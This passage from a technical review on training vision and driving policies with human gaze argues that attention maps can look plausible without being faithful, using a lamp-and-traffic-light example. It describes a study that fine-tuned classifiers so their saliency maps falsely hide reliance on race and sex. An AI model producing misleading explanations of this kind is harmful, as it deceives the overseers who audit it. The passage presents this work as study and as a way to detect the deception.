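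Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, offer another reason why human maps seemed useless. The networks in these studies receive only an object detector's output, which can be wrong. In their GQA experiments, the detector correctly identified all the necessary objects for only 30% of the training questions. If the detector has mistaken a cow for a rock, a loss that makes the network attend to that region teaches it to treat rocks as evidence of cows.

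The researchers corrected the relevant objects in the training inputs, then tested the networks on questions for which the detector had found everything needed. With uncorrected training inputs, penalizing model attention lowered accuracy on the changed test from 55.9% to 55.3%. With corrected inputs, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.2%. Accuracy on familiar questions rose by only 1.3 points, so 2.3 points of the gain were specific to the changed test.

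Even a plain attention loss can work when the marked region contains the evidence. But correcting the inputs helped more than the attention loss did, and it required detailed annotations of every scene. The same approach brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where two methods greatly improved the network's grounding without reliably improving its answers.

### A lamp hidden behind a traffic light

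A model can match human attention perfectly and still use the wrong feature. For example, suppose a driving policy takes three image tokens as input: a traffic light, a dashboard lamp and the road. Let x_light be 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is green, and let x_lamp be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. In every training recording, the lamp happens to be on exactly when the light is red. The driver brakes at red lights and spends 95% of the time looking at the traffic light, 2% at the lamp and 3% at the road.

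A transformer's early layers let each token take in information from the others. Suppose they replace the contents of the light's token with the state of the lamp and leave the other two tokens empty:

h_light = x_lamp, h_lamp = 0, h_road = 0

The last layer then attends to the tokens in the same proportions as the driver and rescales the result:

brake = (0.95 · h_light + 0.02 · h_lamp + 0.03 · h_road) / 0.95 = x_lamp

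The model's attention is identical to the gaze distribution, so the alignment loss is zero. The lamp always matches the light in the recordings, so the policy always brakes correctly and the action loss is zero too. But if the lamp burns out, the car will drive through a red light even though 95% of the model's attention is on that light.

A Grad-CAM map of the last layer would look equally reassuring. It would highlight the light's position because the only active feature is there.

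The early layers could also mix the two signals:

h_light = w · x_light + (1 − w) · x_lamp

Every value of w produces the same actions, attention and losses on the training data, so neither more recordings of the same kind nor a larger weight on the alignment loss would help. The value the network learns depends on which signal is easier to pick up, and a lamp that is always in the same place may be easier than a small, distant light in the rain.

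The alignment loss could still help, because it stops the last layer from reading the lamp directly from the lamp's own token. The network has to copy the lamp's state to another token first, and it may learn the color of the traffic light before it learns to do that, though this would need to be tested. Cropping the image to the traffic light before the first layer would prevent the copying altogether.

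In robot policies such as π0, the lamp's state could even stay in its own token. The tokens that produce the movement could read it directly, because Pani and Yang's penalty doesn't apply to their attention. ActGaze's penalty does, but it wouldn't prevent the copying.

The example is deliberately extreme, but experiments have found the same gap between attention and output in real networks. *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision* (Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2019) trained a captioning network to attend to the correct object as it wrote each word. The score for attending to the right place nearly doubled, from 11.8 to 22.8, but a standard score for caption quality rose only from 59.6 to 61.1. The network's recurrent layers carry information from one word to the next, so a word doesn't have to depend on the region the network attends to when writing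 it.

Text classifiers behave similarly. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained them to attend to the words that people had marked as reasons for a label. Model attention became more human-like on all three datasets, but classification performance stayed about the same on two and fell on the third. The researchers distinguish between a plausible attention map, which resembles human reasoning, and a faithful one, which shows what the model used. The alignment loss in the lamp example makes the map plausible without making it faithful.

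A plausible map may make people trust a model more. Selvaraju's group also applied HINT to image captioning and showed people the saliency maps. Participants found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original in 33.1%. Yet HINT barely changed caption quality, raising a standard score from 0.90 to 0.92 on a test with unfamiliar combinations of objects and lowering it from 1.06 to 1.04 on the ordinary test.

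### Networks trained to show a chosen map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, produced misleading saliency maps on purpose. They fine-tuned three standard ImageNet classifiers with the loss

L = L_class + λ · (average squared difference between the saliency map and a chosen map)

This has the same form as several losses that train networks on human attention. But the chosen map here marked the border of the picture, whatever the photo showed. The table gives the results for manipulated Grad-CAM maps. A manipulation counted as successful if the resulting map came close enough to the chosen one.

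| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps successfully manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Few of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are recognizable from the edge of a photo, so the maps almost certainly didn't show what the networks were using.

The group tested this on a DenseNet121 trained with a related loss, which lowered the map's values where they had been highest. They altered parts of each image in the order of importance given by each map and measured how quickly the network's predictions got worse. Using the original map's order damaged the manipulated network's predictions almost exactly as much as it had damaged the original network's. The new map's order did less damage than altering pixels at random. The network therefore still relied on roughly the same regions,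 even though its map had changed.

In another experiment, a classifier that predicted people's incomes relied heavily on race and sex, according to its saliency map. After fine-tuning, the map showed no reliance on either, and accuracy was nearly unchanged. A regulator who checked only the map would have concluded that the bias was gone.

Some maps were harder to manipulate. The researchers tried to make each network's map for "elephant" highlight a fire truck in the same picture, and vice versa. This often worked with VGG19 and ResNet50 but almost never with DenseNet121. Maps averaged over many noisy copies of an image were also more resistant. Producing a convincing false one reduced the network's top-five accuracy (how often the right category was among its five best guesses) by about 10 percentage points.

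Researchers who train on human attention aren't trying to deceive anyone, and human maps usually mark useful regions, so their networks are more likely to use those regions than Heo's were to use the border. But once a loss has trained a map to look human, the resemblance is no longer independent evidence of what the network uses. CheXthought's Grad-CAM maps are more informative because no loss was applied to them, and they didn't become more human-like.

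Later work by Ying and colleagues shows that resemblance to human maps is informative when a saliency map is faithful, meaning that it marks the regions the network used. They analyzed 4 million answers from networks trained on CLEVR-XAI and tested each map's faithfulness by removing or keeping the regions it marked. Among the most faithful maps, those that best matched the relevant regions came with a correct answer about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those that matched worst. Among the least faithful maps, the match was almost unrelated to accuracy.

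They also tried to predict which networks would do well when the common answers changed. Accuracy on familiar questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the changed test, and adding their measures of whether a network was right for the right reasons didn't improve the prediction. Those measures came from familiar data, where a confounder still matches the correct answer.

### Switching the lamp by hand

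The way to find out whether a policy uses the lamp is to change the lamp, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the output changes:

Δ_lamp = average of |π(image with lamp on) − π(image with lamp off)|

Here π is the policy's braking output. This measures how far a policy is from meeting the robustness condition in GABRIL's proposition.

A policy that always brakes would also have a Δ_lamp of zero, so the test needs a second measure, Δ_light, which is the effect of changing the traffic light while the lamp stays the same. The table shows both measures for three versions of the example policy.

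| What the light's token contains | Model attention on the light | Training losses | Δ_lamp | Δ_light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the light (w = 1) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly the lamp (w = 0.3) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only the lamp (w = 0) | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The attention maps and training losses can't tell the three policies apart, but either intervention can.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, ran the counterpart test on question-answering networks. They first found that, on existing tests, many correct answers didn't depend on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, 36% of one network's answers were correct but badly grounded, and only 14% were correct and well grounded.

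They then built a test in which the relevant object changes but the question doesn't. For example, if the question was "What animal is in the picture?" and the answer was "cat", they edited the network's input to turn the cat into a dog or a bird. The networks received the name, attributes and location of each detected object instead of raw pixels, so the researchers could change one object precisely.

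Four trained networks answered 40% to 43% of the original questions correctly, but only 14% to 21% of the edited versions. The edited questions weren't inherently harder, since a rule-based program designed to look up the relevant object improved from 39% to 81% on them. It improved because the edited inputs always contained the right object, while the originals often contained detector errors. After training on inputs in which the relevant objects were always correct, the four networks reached 59% to 64% on the edited questions, without any attention loss or change in the training answers.

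The same approach would work for gaze supervision. Researchers could train copies of a policy on the same demonstrations without gaze, with recorded gaze and with gaze shuffled between scenes. They could then test every copy on the same images, switching the suspected confounder in each. Suppose Δ_lamp is 0.6 without gaze, 0.5 with shuffled gaze and 0.2 with recorded gaze. Gaze supervision would have reduced the policy's reliance on the lamp by 0.4, and 0.3 of that would depend on matching the gaze to the right scene. If Δ_light did not fall, the reduction would not be due to the policy ignoring the scene.

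This needs far fewer robot trials than comparing success rates, because the policy can process both versions of a recorded image without moving the robot. A policy that generates actions from random noise should use the same noise for both versions.

The test requires researchers to know or guess the confounder, though comparing ActGaze's scores with recorded gaze could suggest candidates. Editing an image can also introduce artifacts that themselves change the output, so researchers should make a similar edit to an irrelevant part of the image for comparison. And a small change in braking on one frame may have no lasting effect or may lead to a collision as the car keeps moving. The final step is therefore to let the policy drive in a simulator where the lamp no longer follows the traffic light, and count how often it runs a red light or stops at a green one.
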